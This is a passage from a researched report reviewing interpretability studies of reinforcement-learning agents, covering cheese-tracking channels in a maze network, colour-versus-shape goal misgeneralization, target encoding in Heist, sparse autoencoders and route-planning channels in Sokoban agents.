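| The corner is that way | 0.5 | 60.9 | 2 | 67 |
| The mouse's most likely move is that way | 99.7 | 95.1 | 98 | 98 |

When the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse still went up in about 95 per cent of the mazes where channel 121 had a high sum. Going up took it towards the cheese in 34.7 per cent of these mazes and towards the corner in 60.4 per cent. For channel 73, the figures were 33 and 65 per cent. The results were so similar that Betley checked three times for a mistake. The similarity may come from the game, because up and right play the same role in reaching the top-right corner.

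If an investigator had used the training mazes to label channel 121 "the cheese is up," the label would have been right 99.5% of the time in those mazes but only 39.1% of the time in the others. The mouse responded to the channel the same way in both.

It is uncertain how much of this is due to the training region itself. Betley points out that the decision square is on average closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the region, and did not control for this. Mini and colleagues had left mazes with the cheese in the region out of their own statistics, partly because the cheese is then probably only a few steps from the decision square. Channel 121 might therefore indicate the way to the cheese whenever the cheese is near the mouse, in any part of the maze. Betley also found that the channel was less likely to indicate the way to the cheese the further the cheese was from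 the corner, which matches the strongest effect in the agent's behaviour. That comparison doesn't control for the distance between mouse and cheese either.

The 39.1 per cent figure also needs a baseline, which is how often the cheese is up at decision squares in general. Going up often leads towards a corner at the top of the maze, whereas cheese outside the region can be in any direction. Without the baseline, we can't tell how much information about the cheese is left in a high sum.

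In both sets of mazes, the sum never exceeded 30 when going up led to neither the cheese nor the corner. The channel therefore reflects more than a fixed preference for going up, and the network seems to have computed a route to the cheese or the corner by this layer.

### Setting channel 121 to zero

If the dense layers make going up more likely when channel 121 has a high sum, removing the channel should help in mazes where going up is usually a mistake. Betley tested this on 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mazes were 15×15, because the agent hardly ever reaches cheese in that corner of a 25×25 maze. The original network and a copy with channel 121 set to zero each played every maze once.

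| Percentage of mazes | Original reached the cheese | Original did not |
|---|---|---|
| Edited network reached the cheese | 36.6 | 15.7 |
| Edited network did not | 3.5 | 42.2 |

With the edit, the success rate rose from about 40 to about 52 per cent. The agent's actions are partly random, so two runs of the same network would also end differently in some mazes, but gains and losses should then be about equally common. The agent reached the cheese only with the edit in 157 mazes and only without it in 35, a difference far too large to be chance.

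The experiment shows that the channel affects what the agent does, but it is weaker evidence of what the channel represents. With the cheese at the bottom of the maze, almost any edit that makes the mouse less likely to go up should help. Two further tests would be useful, but Betley reports neither. One is to zero channel 121 with the cheese in the top-left corner, which should lower the success rate if the channel sends the mouse up towards either destination. The other is to zero channel 73 with the cheese at the bottom right, which should also lower the success rate, since the mouse has to go right.

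The edited agent still reached the cheese in more than half of the mazes, and winding routes usually include some upward moves, so other channels must also be able to send the mouse up. When Betley zeroed the 16 channels that seemed most important for the original pair of mazes, the agent's preferred moves changed greatly, but in the maze shown it would still have gone to the cheese.

Betley thought that last test was weak. Channels 121 and 21 are often close to zero, so zero is a normal value for them. But channel 7 in this layer ranges from about 20 to 55, and resampling would be a better test for a channel like that.

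### One signal, two destinations

Langosco and colleagues attribute the misgeneralization in their first maze experiment to an ambiguity between a visual feature, the cheese, and a positional one, the top right, which are in different places only when the agent is tested. Channels 121 and 73 show how such an ambiguity can appear inside a network. Their signal can be labeled "the way to the cheese" or "the way to the corner", and both labels are correct for most of the route through a training maze.

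In this network, however, training did separate them a little. In some training mazes the paths to the cheese and the corner split shortly before the end, and there a high sum almost always matched the path to the cheese. "The way to the corner" was therefore a wrong label even for the mazes most like those in training. Training never required the network to choose between the corner and cheese far from it. In mazes that do require this choice, each label is right some of the time.

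"Go up" is the label that holds in both sets of mazes. Other agents have similar channels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, describes an agent for the box-pushing game Sokoban that has one "next action" channel per direction just before the output. By editing these channels, the researchers could make the agent take a different move of their choice more than 99 per cent of the time. But a label that names a move doesn't explain what the move is for, since an agent that always went to the cheese would also need something near its output that meant "go up".

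For the same reason, channel 121 is probably not where the misgeneralization begins. Betley proposes that many components each push for a particular action, the last layers add up the pushes, and the mouse moves in the direction with the largest total. This leaves open why some components are active on the way to the top right. Betley's wild guess is that the agent first learned to go to the corner and later shifted towards the cheese, and that training stopped once the agent always succeeded, before the old goal had disappeared. A reader recognised this as shard theory's picture of several motives competing for control.

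The published figures suggest that little of the competition is between channels 73 and 121. If both had sums above 30 in the same maze, the mouse would have to go against at least one of them. With the cheese outside the training region, it went against channel 121 in 4.9 per cent of the mazes where that channel's sum was above 30, and against channel 73 in 2 per cent. If the two channels exceed 30 about equally often, as the symmetry of the game suggests, both did so in at most about 7 per cent of the mazes where either did. They may still compete at lower sums, but in most of these mazes the network seems to have determined the direction before the dense layers.

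Betley also suspects that a network trained on mazes with less regular walls might have no channel that simply means "go up".

### Saliency maps and feature maps

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined a maze network from the same series, mostly by eye. For a few mazes, they recorded the action probabilities and drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output.

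In a maze without cheese, the agent went up with a probability of over 80 per cent. This could have been a general preference for going up, so the researchers gave it a choice between going up and going left, which led to the corner. It went left with a probability of 96 per cent. This fits the finding that channel 121's activation was never high where going up led nowhere useful.

The saliency maps were harder to interpret. In a maze with the cheese at the bottom left, the map highlighted a broad area at the top right and hardly any of the cheese, and the agent went right with a probability of 69 per cent. When the agent was equally far from the cheese and the top-right boundary, the map highlighted the cheese strongly, yet the agent still moved away from it. Trim and Grayston wondered whether the top-right corner was a subgoal on the way to the cheese, so they started the agent there. It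 went down with a probability of about 51 per cent and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10 per cent, which counts against the idea.

A saliency map shows that a pixel affects an output, but not whether the pixel attracts the agent. A simpler explanation for the highlighted cheese is that it may have made the agent less likely to go right, but not by enough to change its move.

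Feature maps, which are pictures of single channels, showed walls, paths and corners in the first layer. In the next block, several channels were active near the mouse, but none was active only at the cheese. This observation is less certain because the figure's caption has "cheese" where the text has "mouse". The lack of a cheese-only channel need not conflict with the eleven cheese-tracking channels, because moving the cheese can reveal a channel that a single picture would not.

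Trim and Grayston's other method treats all the activations at one position as a single point and groups similar points, so it can detect patterns spread over many channels. In the first layer, it found groups for the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners. In the next layer they examined, the mouse's group had begun to spread along the corridors, and they saw fuzzy patterns that looked like "mouse goes right" along one path and "mouse goes up" along another. They compared this to flood fill, an algorithm that spreads from a starting square into every open neighbour. If they are right, the network starts working out directions very early. At the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, the automatic grouping stopped working well.

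In later notes on the project, *N Dimensional Interactive Scatter Plot (ndisp)*, Trim reports that newer tools still did not reveal a representation of the cheese. Trim thinks the tools are probably the problem, since Mini and colleagues clearly found such a representation. Trim also calls the results too subjective to support firm conclusions.

The notes also suggest that the network progressively simplifies the maze, for example by dropping dead ends. Some corridors might therefore be missing from the activations at the layer where an investigator edits the cheese-tracking channels. Retargeting the mouse to the end of such a corridor would fail however well the edit imitated cheese. Real cheese is present from the first layer, so it could cause the network to keep the corridor. To check this, an investigator could train a classifier to detect each corridor from the activations at the edited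 layer, and see whether it is more accurate when there is cheese at the end.

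## When the label names the wrong visual property

In the maze experiments described so far, an agent that missed the cheese was often heading for a particular place. Langosco and colleagues also trained a maze agent with a yellow diagonal line in place of the cheese. They put the line somewhere random in each maze, so no place could stand in for the goal. Every rewarded object was both yellow and a line, so the reward did not favor one property over the other.

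Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but usually went to the gem. In mazes where it could reach the gem without passing through the line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102). They described its behavioural objective as navigating to the yellow object, and concluded that it had generalized by colour rather than shape. In an earlier version of the experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem went to a yellow star instead of a red gem.

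The training reward fits "reach yellow things" and "reach lines" equally well, so choosing the gem is goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant lines.

### Lines that disappeared from the picture

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) first repeated the experiment with the original code. Agents trained with different random seeds again went reliably to the yellow gem. But the game draws each maze at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to 64×64 for the network, so a square in the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the picture erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20 per cent.

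If the two objects disappear independently, about 40 per cent of test pictures contain a gem but no line, and only about 40 per cent contain both. When only one object is visible, going to it is not evidence that the agent prefers its colour. Even when the objects were visible, they covered only one to four pixels, so there was little shape to recognise. The yellow gem was also a slightly different shade from the yellow line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

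Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler game. All mazes were 5×5 squares with no padding, so each square was about 13 pixels wide. The mazes had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours, with red, green and blue values each set to 0 or 255. Training an agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, which let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

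They measured preference and capability separately, usually on 1,000 new levels per agent for each pair of objects:

- Preference was the share of levels in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20 per cent of the time on the way, so they counted 80 per cent as a full preference.
- Capability was the average length of an episode. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random took 96.

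The average length is an imperfect measure, because an agent that gets stuck in a few levels can have a high average even if it does well in the rest. Some agents averaged 38 steps when both objects were invisible, so they had learned something about searching a maze that did not depend on detecting a goal.

The first agent they trained to reach a yellow line chose the yellow gem over the red line 81 per cent of the time, in 4 steps on average, which counts as a full preference by their measure. The original result therefore does not depend on disappearing lines.

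### Changing the colour of the line

They then trained 100 agents to reach the yellow line, changing only the random seed. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, and a few had no preference.

When a green line replaced the red one, many of these agents switched from the yellow gem to the line. Simply valuing colour over shape would not explain this switch, since green is not yellow either. With a blue line, all of the agents preferred the gem, and some became less capable.

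Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by the way the network receives colour. It has red, green and blue input channels, but no yellow one.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The yellow gem and the red line both have a value of 255 in the red channel, so a network that used only this channel could tell them apart by shape but not by colour. In the green channel, the gem is 255 and the line is 0, so the line is invisible against a black background.

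Objects that a person calls the same colour can also differ in one colour channel. Suppose one gem is bright yellow (255, 255, 0) and another is pale yellow (255, 255, 150). Their red and green values are the same, but only the pale gem stands out from a black background in the blue channel.

A simple detector shows why training leaves the choice of channel open. Suppose that it responds to a pixel with

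$$aR + bG + cB$$

where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the pixel's three values and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights. Its response is $255(a+b)$ to yellow, $255a$ to red and $255b$ to green. A detector with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ responds to the yellow line exactly as strongly as one with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Only the first responds to a red line, and only the second to a green one. The CoinRun critic had the same freedom in dividing credit between the coin and the wall.

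On this account, an agent that relies on the green channel picks the yellow gem over a red line because it hardly detects the line. The same agent detects a green line and a yellow gem equally well. If only the channel mattered, choices between these two would split evenly, but many agents preferred the line. Shape, or something related to it such as the number of coloured pixels, must also have affected their choices.

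### How well the explanation holds up

The explanation doesn't immediately explain the difference between red and green lines, since yellow contains equal amounts of red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the difference came from the game's nine background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels and could make a line easier to detect in one channel than another. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines were much more similar.

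When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. This choice suggests which channel each agent relies on. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line over the red line should also prefer the yellow gem over the red line. They tended to, and a regression explained 56 per cent of the variation between agents ($R^2 = 0.56$).

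That relationship is fairly strong, but it leaves 44 per cent of the variation unexplained. Chance in the tests can account for very little of this, because each agent was tested on 1,000 levels, which gives each preference a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. One agent, Agent-8894 (named after its random seed), preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so "wants lines" is a better label for it than "wants yellow things". Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned both colour and shape but gave more weight to shape.

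In a further experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible in only one color channel. They expected no misgeneralization, but when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each object. The researchers could not explain this result.

In another test, some of these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they treated the lines as walls. This may mean that the detector's $b$ is negative, in which case a yellow line would produce a weaker response than a red gem. Training on red lines does not determine $b$, but the colours of the walls and the mouse might.

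### Same training, different preferences

In the test with a green line and a yellow gem, Agent-3016 preferred the line and Agent-3472 preferred the gem, according to the forum version of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. Both agents were fully capable and had the same reward, network design and training algorithm, but different seeds. The seed sets both the network's initial weights and the training levels, so the comparison does not show whether the weights or the levels led to the different preferences.

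"The agent wants yellow things" is therefore a claim about one trained network, and it can't be derived from the training setup. It can be false even for a network that always picks the yellow gem over a red line. All but a few of the first 100 agents preferred the gem in that test, but many preferred a green line to the gem, so some agents must have done both. The label is wrong for those agents, because an agent that wanted yellow things would not choose a green line over a yellow gem. "Lines that are bright in the green channel" might describe their goal better, but few people would think of that label after watching them collect yellow lines.

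Testing one agent more often does not show how much agents differ. Langosco and colleagues' 102 trials give a standard error of about 3 percentage points, but only for the agent they tested. They report that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found the same for the red line. Differences between agents became obvious only with a different test object.

To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The researchers found it by searching the results for anything unusual, and a single case gives only a rough idea of how common such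 agents are.

Similar variation had already appeared in image classifiers. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 15 copies of one network with different seeds and tested whether each matched objects by shape or colour. On one set of photographs, the networks chose the shape match 62.8 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, although their accuracy was almost identical. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports an effect of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three reinforcement learning runs with the same objective. Each result was statistically significant on its own, so someone with only one run could have been confident of the wrong sign.

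Seeds do not always matter this much. The ten CoinRun agents from Shah, Varma and colleagues had different seeds but generally ran past the coin. Most of the work on the maze network's cheese-tracking channels, however, concerns a single training run, and another run could have divided cheese-tracking among its channels differently.

### What nobody read from the network

All this evidence about colour channels comes from behaviour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek observed which objects the agents reached and how long they took. They inferred that an agent detects its goal through the green channel, without examining any weights or activations. Ritter and colleagues note the same limitation of their own tests, which showed a preference for shape but not the mechanism behind it.

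In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) give an example of reading a network's use of colour from its weights. They trained one small convolutional network to name objects by shape and another to name them by colour, then displayed the first layer's weights separately for red, green and blue. The weights looked identical across the three colours in the network trained on shape, but differed in the one trained on colour.

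An investigator could do the same with the maze agents, whose first layer also has separate weights for each input channel. If the explanation is right, Agent-3016 should depend more on green than Agent-3472. The weights alone would not be enough to test this, because later layers may not use a first-layer channel that responds strongly to green. A more direct test is to erase the yellow line from only the green input channel and see whether the agent still finds the line. On a black background, this is the same as showing the agent a red line with no other object in the maze. The investigator would still have to edit activations inside the network to find out where it combines colour and shape.

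### Later agents that generalized by shape

In the closest later extension, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. In contrast to the earlier result, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did.

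Whether an agent preferred shape or colour depended on the particular shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Brown and Young also fitted a model to estimate how strongly each property drives generalization, which gave strengths of 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and plus signs, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Agents trained on black objects, which were the same colour as the maze walls, generalized by shape.

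Earlier training also affected what an agent valued. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than one trained only on the red cross.

These results count against "colour over shape" as a general description of what maze agents learn, but they do not refute the colour-channel explanation. Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects each used a single input channel, so none gave the agent a choice between two channels, as a yellow line does. Their network design was also different, and their pictures were larger, with 16×16 pixels for each square.

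Brown and Young replaced the labels "colour" and "shape" with a score for every object, fitted to each agent's choices. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of pairs left out of the fitting. Unlike either label, the scores can describe an agent that prefers crosses to red things and red things to diamonds. They are still a summary of behaviour, however. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed, so the contrast between the red-cross and red-diamond agents could be partly due to chance in training. The averages over many agents are less affected by this problem.

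## Agents with several targets, and agents that plan

During training, each of the agents described so far had only one kind of object to reach at a time. The maze network has eleven channels that track the cheese, but because cheese was its only target, those channels might represent either cheese in particular or whatever the agent is pursuing. A game with several targets can distinguish these possibilities. If a network has a separate group of channels for each target, an investigator could label each group and stop the agent from pursuing one target without affecting its pursuit of the others.

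Researchers at the University of Cape Town looked for such groups in a network that plays Heist, another Procgen game. The work was part of a master's thesis intended to extend Mini and colleagues' study of the maze network.

### Three keys and a gem

In Heist, the agent has to reach a gem in a maze. Up to three locked doors block the way, and each opens only with the key of the same colour. The agent always needs the keys in the order blue, green, red. Only the gem gives a reward, and it is worth 10.

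The network has the same reduced design as the CoinRun network, with five convolutional layers. It trained with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels. Its average reward reached 9.99, so it almost never failed.

The researchers then built a cross-shaped maze with no doors and put the three keys and the gem in different arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, its intended objective, but it took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. In ordinary Heist levels every key opens a door, so training gave the agent no reason to ignore keys. Arghal and colleagues' language model also collected keys that opened nothing.

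### One channel, four levels of activation

To see how the network represents the four objects, the researchers recorded a run through a T-shaped maze with a single object at the end of one arm. At every step they made four versions of the picture, which differed only in the object shown (blue key, green key, red key or gem). They then averaged each channel's activations over all positions.

In the channels that varied most between objects, all four objects produced curves of nearly the same shape at different heights. The average correlation between the curves was 0.956 in the fourth convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fifth. The researchers did not find one set of channels that was active for the blue key and another for the green key. They concluded that the target is encoded in how strongly channels activate, rather than in which channels are active.

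The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the walls and the agent's position are identical in all four pictures. Suppose a channel's average activation at time $t$ with object $k$ in the maze is

$$\bar{a}_k(t) = m(t) + o_k$$

where $m(t)$ comes from the rest of the picture and $o_k$ from the object. The four curves are then perfectly correlated whatever the values of $o_k$. A channel with values of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would respond to the blue key alone, and one with values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would respond to all four objects, but the correlation would be 1 in both cases. The better evidence for shared channels is that the four curves have different heights.

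In the first layer, by contrast, five single channels identified blue keys with over 90 per cent accuracy, five others did so for red keys, and three did so for the gem. But a first-layer activation depends on only a few pixels, and the doors have the same colours as the keys, so "blue" might be a better label than "blue key" for one of the first five channels.

### Adding the same number to every activation

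If the strength of the activations encodes the target, making them all stronger or weaker might change the target. The researchers tested this in the cross-shaped maze by adding the same number, the offset, to every activation in a layer. The table shows the highest rates they report for each object in two of the layers.

| Layer edited | Offset | Object | How often the agent took it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
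| None | 0 | Blue key | 93 |
| Fifth convolutional | +4.8 | Green key | 94 |
| Fifth convolutional | −5.8 | Red key | 52 |
| Second convolutional | +0.30 | Red key | 75 |
| Second convolutional | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2 |

The agent still found its way through the maze, although it more often collected nothing at extreme offsets. Offsets redirected it much more precisely than the researchers' other attempts, including steering vectors like the cheese vector. Offsets in the later layers were the least effective at getting the agent to the gem. Those in the fifth layer worked only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the first layer.

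The researchers explain the switch from blue to green by noting that, in an ordinary game, a channel's average activation jumps each time the agent collects an object. In channel 18 of the fifth layer, for example, it rose from −12.6 at the start of one episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding 4.8 everywhere would therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when the agent already has the blue key and needs the green one.

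By the same reasoning, a larger positive offset should send the agent to the red key and then to the gem, and a negative offset should leave it heading for the blue key. But in the fifth layer a negative offset sent the agent to the red key, and in the second layer a positive one did. The researchers are unsure why, and suggest that the signal may somehow wrap around. They also say it is hard to predict which offset will lead to which object.

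Another explanation is that some offsets make the agent favour a direction. The researchers varied each object's position within its arm, but if the green key was always in the same arm, an agent that had become more likely to turn that way would appear to be seeking the key. Repeating the test with the objects swapped between arms would settle this. An offset contains no information about where objects are, so if the agent went to the green key in either arm, the layer must already have contained that key's location while the unedited agent was heading for the blue one.

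### Clamping parts of the maze to zero

The researchers swapped the objects between arms in their next experiment. They had noticed that regions of strongly negative activation followed the corridors the agent still had to visit, and that the activations around an object rose to nearly zero when the agent collected it. They therefore set the activations in chosen regions to zero, a technique called clamping, and left the maze unchanged.

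When the researchers clamped three arms of the cross, the agent went to the fourth in every test. In one example, it went to the green key instead of the blue one. After the researchers shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the clamped regions. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep it out every time, but omitting one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25 per cent.

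This is stronger evidence than the offsets, because zero is a normal value for these channels. It also suggests that the 13 channels carry information about places rather than particular objects, because the agent turned away from the other clamped objects as well as the blue key. An investigator who had tested only the blue key might have called them "blue-key channels".

The researchers say both that the negative activations mark places the agent still has to visit and that they suppress future targets until the agent is ready for them. These two descriptions do not fit together well. If the activations suppressed targets, setting them to zero should have made an arm more attractive, but the agent avoided the arm. The clamping results therefore favour the first description.

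The negative numbers may matter less than that description suggests. The CoinRun network sets negative numbers to zero after each convolution. If the Heist network does the same, −12.6 has the same effect on its later layers as 0, and clamping must work by removing positive activations from the same region.

Clamping all the channels in an arm also removes all the layer's information about that arm, including its walls and any object there. The agent may go to the fourth arm because it is the only one the later layers can still detect. Grietzer raised the same possibility for the cheese vector with the hiding hypothesis. A more selective test would remove the object but keep the corridor, by replacing the activations in an arm with those from the same maze when that arm is empty.

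### Reading the current target from each layer

The researchers also trained linear probes on each layer's activations to predict which object the agent currently had to reach and which direction it had to move in.

| Layer | Current target (% correct) | Direction (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 20.0 | 25.1 |
| Second convolutional | 96.6 | 42.7 |
| Fourth convolutional | 99.3 | 63.6 |
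| Fifth convolutional | 97.6 | 51.7 |
| First dense | 87.5 | 62.9 |
| Second dense | 76.8 | 67.3 |
| Third dense | 20.4 | 21.1 |

They interpret this as a two-stage process, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the dense layers compute how to get there. The fall in target accuracy after the fourth convolutional layer fits this interpretation. The direction figures fit it less well, since the best dense layer is only 3.7 percentage points ahead of the best convolutional one.

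Two of the rows are also hard to believe. A linear probe can ignore every channel except one, so a probe on the whole first layer should do at least as well as the layer's best single channel on the same task. Single channels in that layer identified particular objects with over 90 per cent accuracy, but the probe for the current target did no better than guessing, so either the two tests measured different things or the probe trained badly. The result for the third dense layer is also odd, because a competent agent's output should show which way it is about to go.

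A probe could also score well even if the network doesn't represent any object as its current target. In an ordinary level, the keys still in the picture determine which one the agent needs next, so the probe could succeed by detecting that the blue key is still there.

*Searching for Goals* studies an agent that plays Craftax, a survival and crafting game with many possible goals. Probes on the agent's activations predicted its likely next goals with high accuracy, but probes given only the raw observation did about as well, because what the agent sees and carries usually makes the best next step obvious. The Heist probes need the same comparison with probes given only the raw image.

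### Sparse autoencoders

A channel that responds to several objects might be mixing features that a better method could separate. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a layer's activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which can be strongly active at once, and learns to reconstruct the activations from that list. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one thing, even if the original channels mix several.

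The Cape Town researchers trained five autoencoders on each of the last two convolutional layers, giving each autoencoder four times as many features as the layer had channels. When they replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the agent performed at 99.6 per cent of its original level for one layer and 102 per cent for the other. But the autoencoders did not learn one feature for each object.

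To test the features, the researchers set one feature to a chosen value at a single place in a forked maze and recorded which object the agent went to. The same feature could draw the agent to different objects, depending on the value. The network's original channels had behaved similarly. The researchers took this as confirmation that the sharing of features between objects is a real property of the network.

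That conclusion is too strong. An autoencoder with 128 features for 32 channels could reproduce a layer almost perfectly by copying each channel, using one feature for its positive values and another for its negative ones. The features would then behave like the channels. Training discourages this copying by penalising active features, but nearly perfect reproduction can indicate that the penalty was too weak to prevent it. Most of the successful edits also used values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they show how the later layers respond to extreme inputs, not how the agent normally chooses a target.

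Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results on other agents. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, a paper from MIT's PRIMES programme, DuPlessie trained one on a small network that plays the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The autoencoder converted 512 activations near the network's output into 2,048 features, of which at most 50 could be active at once. About 80 per cent never became active in 1,000 games, which left roughly 410 features, fewer than the 512 original activations.

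The agent sometimes went for power-ups when ghosts were chasing it, but neither of the two features that DuPlessie describes in detail is about a target. One activates when the player is moving left along the bottom of the screen, and makes turning back less likely. The other activates when the player is losing its last life, and pushes the output towards "up and right", although the game ignores the joystick at that moment. A feature can therefore have a clear meaning and a clear effect on the network's output without affecting what the agent achieves.

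DuPlessie compared 24 Ms. Pac-Man agents in *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025) and found that the best players consistently had between 400 and 550 features in use. The game may not need more than that, so the number of unused features may not be a fault of the method.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had more success with an agent that has to work out a hidden rule for sorting shapes into buckets. The agent tries a bucket and switches if the feedback is bad. Some of the autoencoder's features matched particular actions under particular rules. The investigators knew every rule in advance, which makes it easier to recognise a feature that matches one. The match is based on when the features are active, so it does not establish what they cause the agent to do.

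### What "blue-key channel" would mean

The pictures that activate a channel most strongly may not show everything it responds to, as with CoinRun's "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Suppose an investigator collects these pictures for one of the Heist network's later channels, as the CoinRun team did, and finds a blue key in all of them. The obvious label would be "blue-key channel", even though the channel could also respond more weakly to the other three objects. Deleting it to stop the agent from collecting blue keys could then interfere with the agent's pursuit of those objects too.

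A more accurate label would have to include the activation level and the stage of the game, for example "this region still matters, and the blue key comes next". It would also have to specify the layer, since the first layer does seem to have separate detectors for some of the objects.

The researchers suggest that networks with several goals represent them differently from networks with one. That may be right, but the maze network is also much larger, with four times as many channels at the layer Mini and colleagues studied as the Heist network has at the corresponding depth. A network with fewer channels may have to use each one for more purposes. Training the smaller architecture on the cheese maze, or the larger one on Heist, would show whether the number of goals or the size of the network matters.

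Most of the Heist results also come from one saved version of a single network. The researchers found the same spatial pattern in versions saved at other times in training, but the roles of individual channels drifted. A label such as "channel 18 marks where to go next" could therefore become wrong after more training, even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

### Changing goals through a few weights

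The researcher could not steer the Craftax agent through its activations, but could easily redirect it by changing its weights. In *Searching for Goals*, the researcher trained the agent further on a single reward, such as one for killing cows, with a penalty that kept the changes to its weights small, then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to perform as well on the new reward as the fully modified one.

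The experiment shows only that changing a few weights is enough to produce the new behaviour. The original agent may not have stored a goal of killing cows in those weights. The researcher thinks the extra training probably strengthened reflexes that the agent already had, such as attacking a cow when one is near. There was no sign of a general-purpose slot for goals into which an investigator could put any target.

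### Channels for a route in Sokoban

A network can also represent how it will get to a target. The clearest examples come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The Sokoban agents studied have a memory, unlike the maze and CoinRun networks, and they repeat their internal calculation three times before every move.

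Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the raw observation, a check that the Craftax probes failed. When drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 more rounds of calculation.

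To test whether the agent follows these paths, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never step here" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. When they made this edit in the last of the network's three memory layers, the agent took the long route and still solved the level 98.8 per cent of the time. With random directions of similar size, it did so 27.8 per cent of the time on average, but the standard deviation was 37.9 percentage points, so some of them worked quite well. The contrast was clearer in levels where a box had two possible routes. There, the probe's directions succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time and random ones 4.1 per cent.

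The boxes ended up on their targets either way, so the edit changed the agent's route but not its goal. An investigator who saw only the detour could easily have mistaken it for a change of goal.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the paths in a similar agent from individual channels, without probes. A high activation at a square in one of these channels means that if a box (or, in other channels, the agent) is on that square, it will move in the channel's direction. They counted 59 path channels among the 96. Only eight channels encoded where things are, and those mostly marked the target squares.

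They tested these labels by repeatedly erasing what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and letting the network recalculate it from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels.

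The target channels are essential despite this result, because the network builds its paths backwards from the targets as well as forwards from the boxes. The target squares are visible in every picture, so the network can work out their locations again as soon as the stored values are gone. A half-finished plan is not in the picture and takes many rounds of calculation to rebuild. The test measures what the agent needs to remember, which is the plan more than the target locations.

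The way the paths grow also explains why the agent generally takes the shorter of two routes, a preference that an observer might describe as a goal, since every step in Sokoban reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not represent a route's length. Each path grows by a few squares in every round of calculation, so a short one usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses competing paths. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. They suspect that the critic does take length into account, probably by counting the active squares in the path channels.
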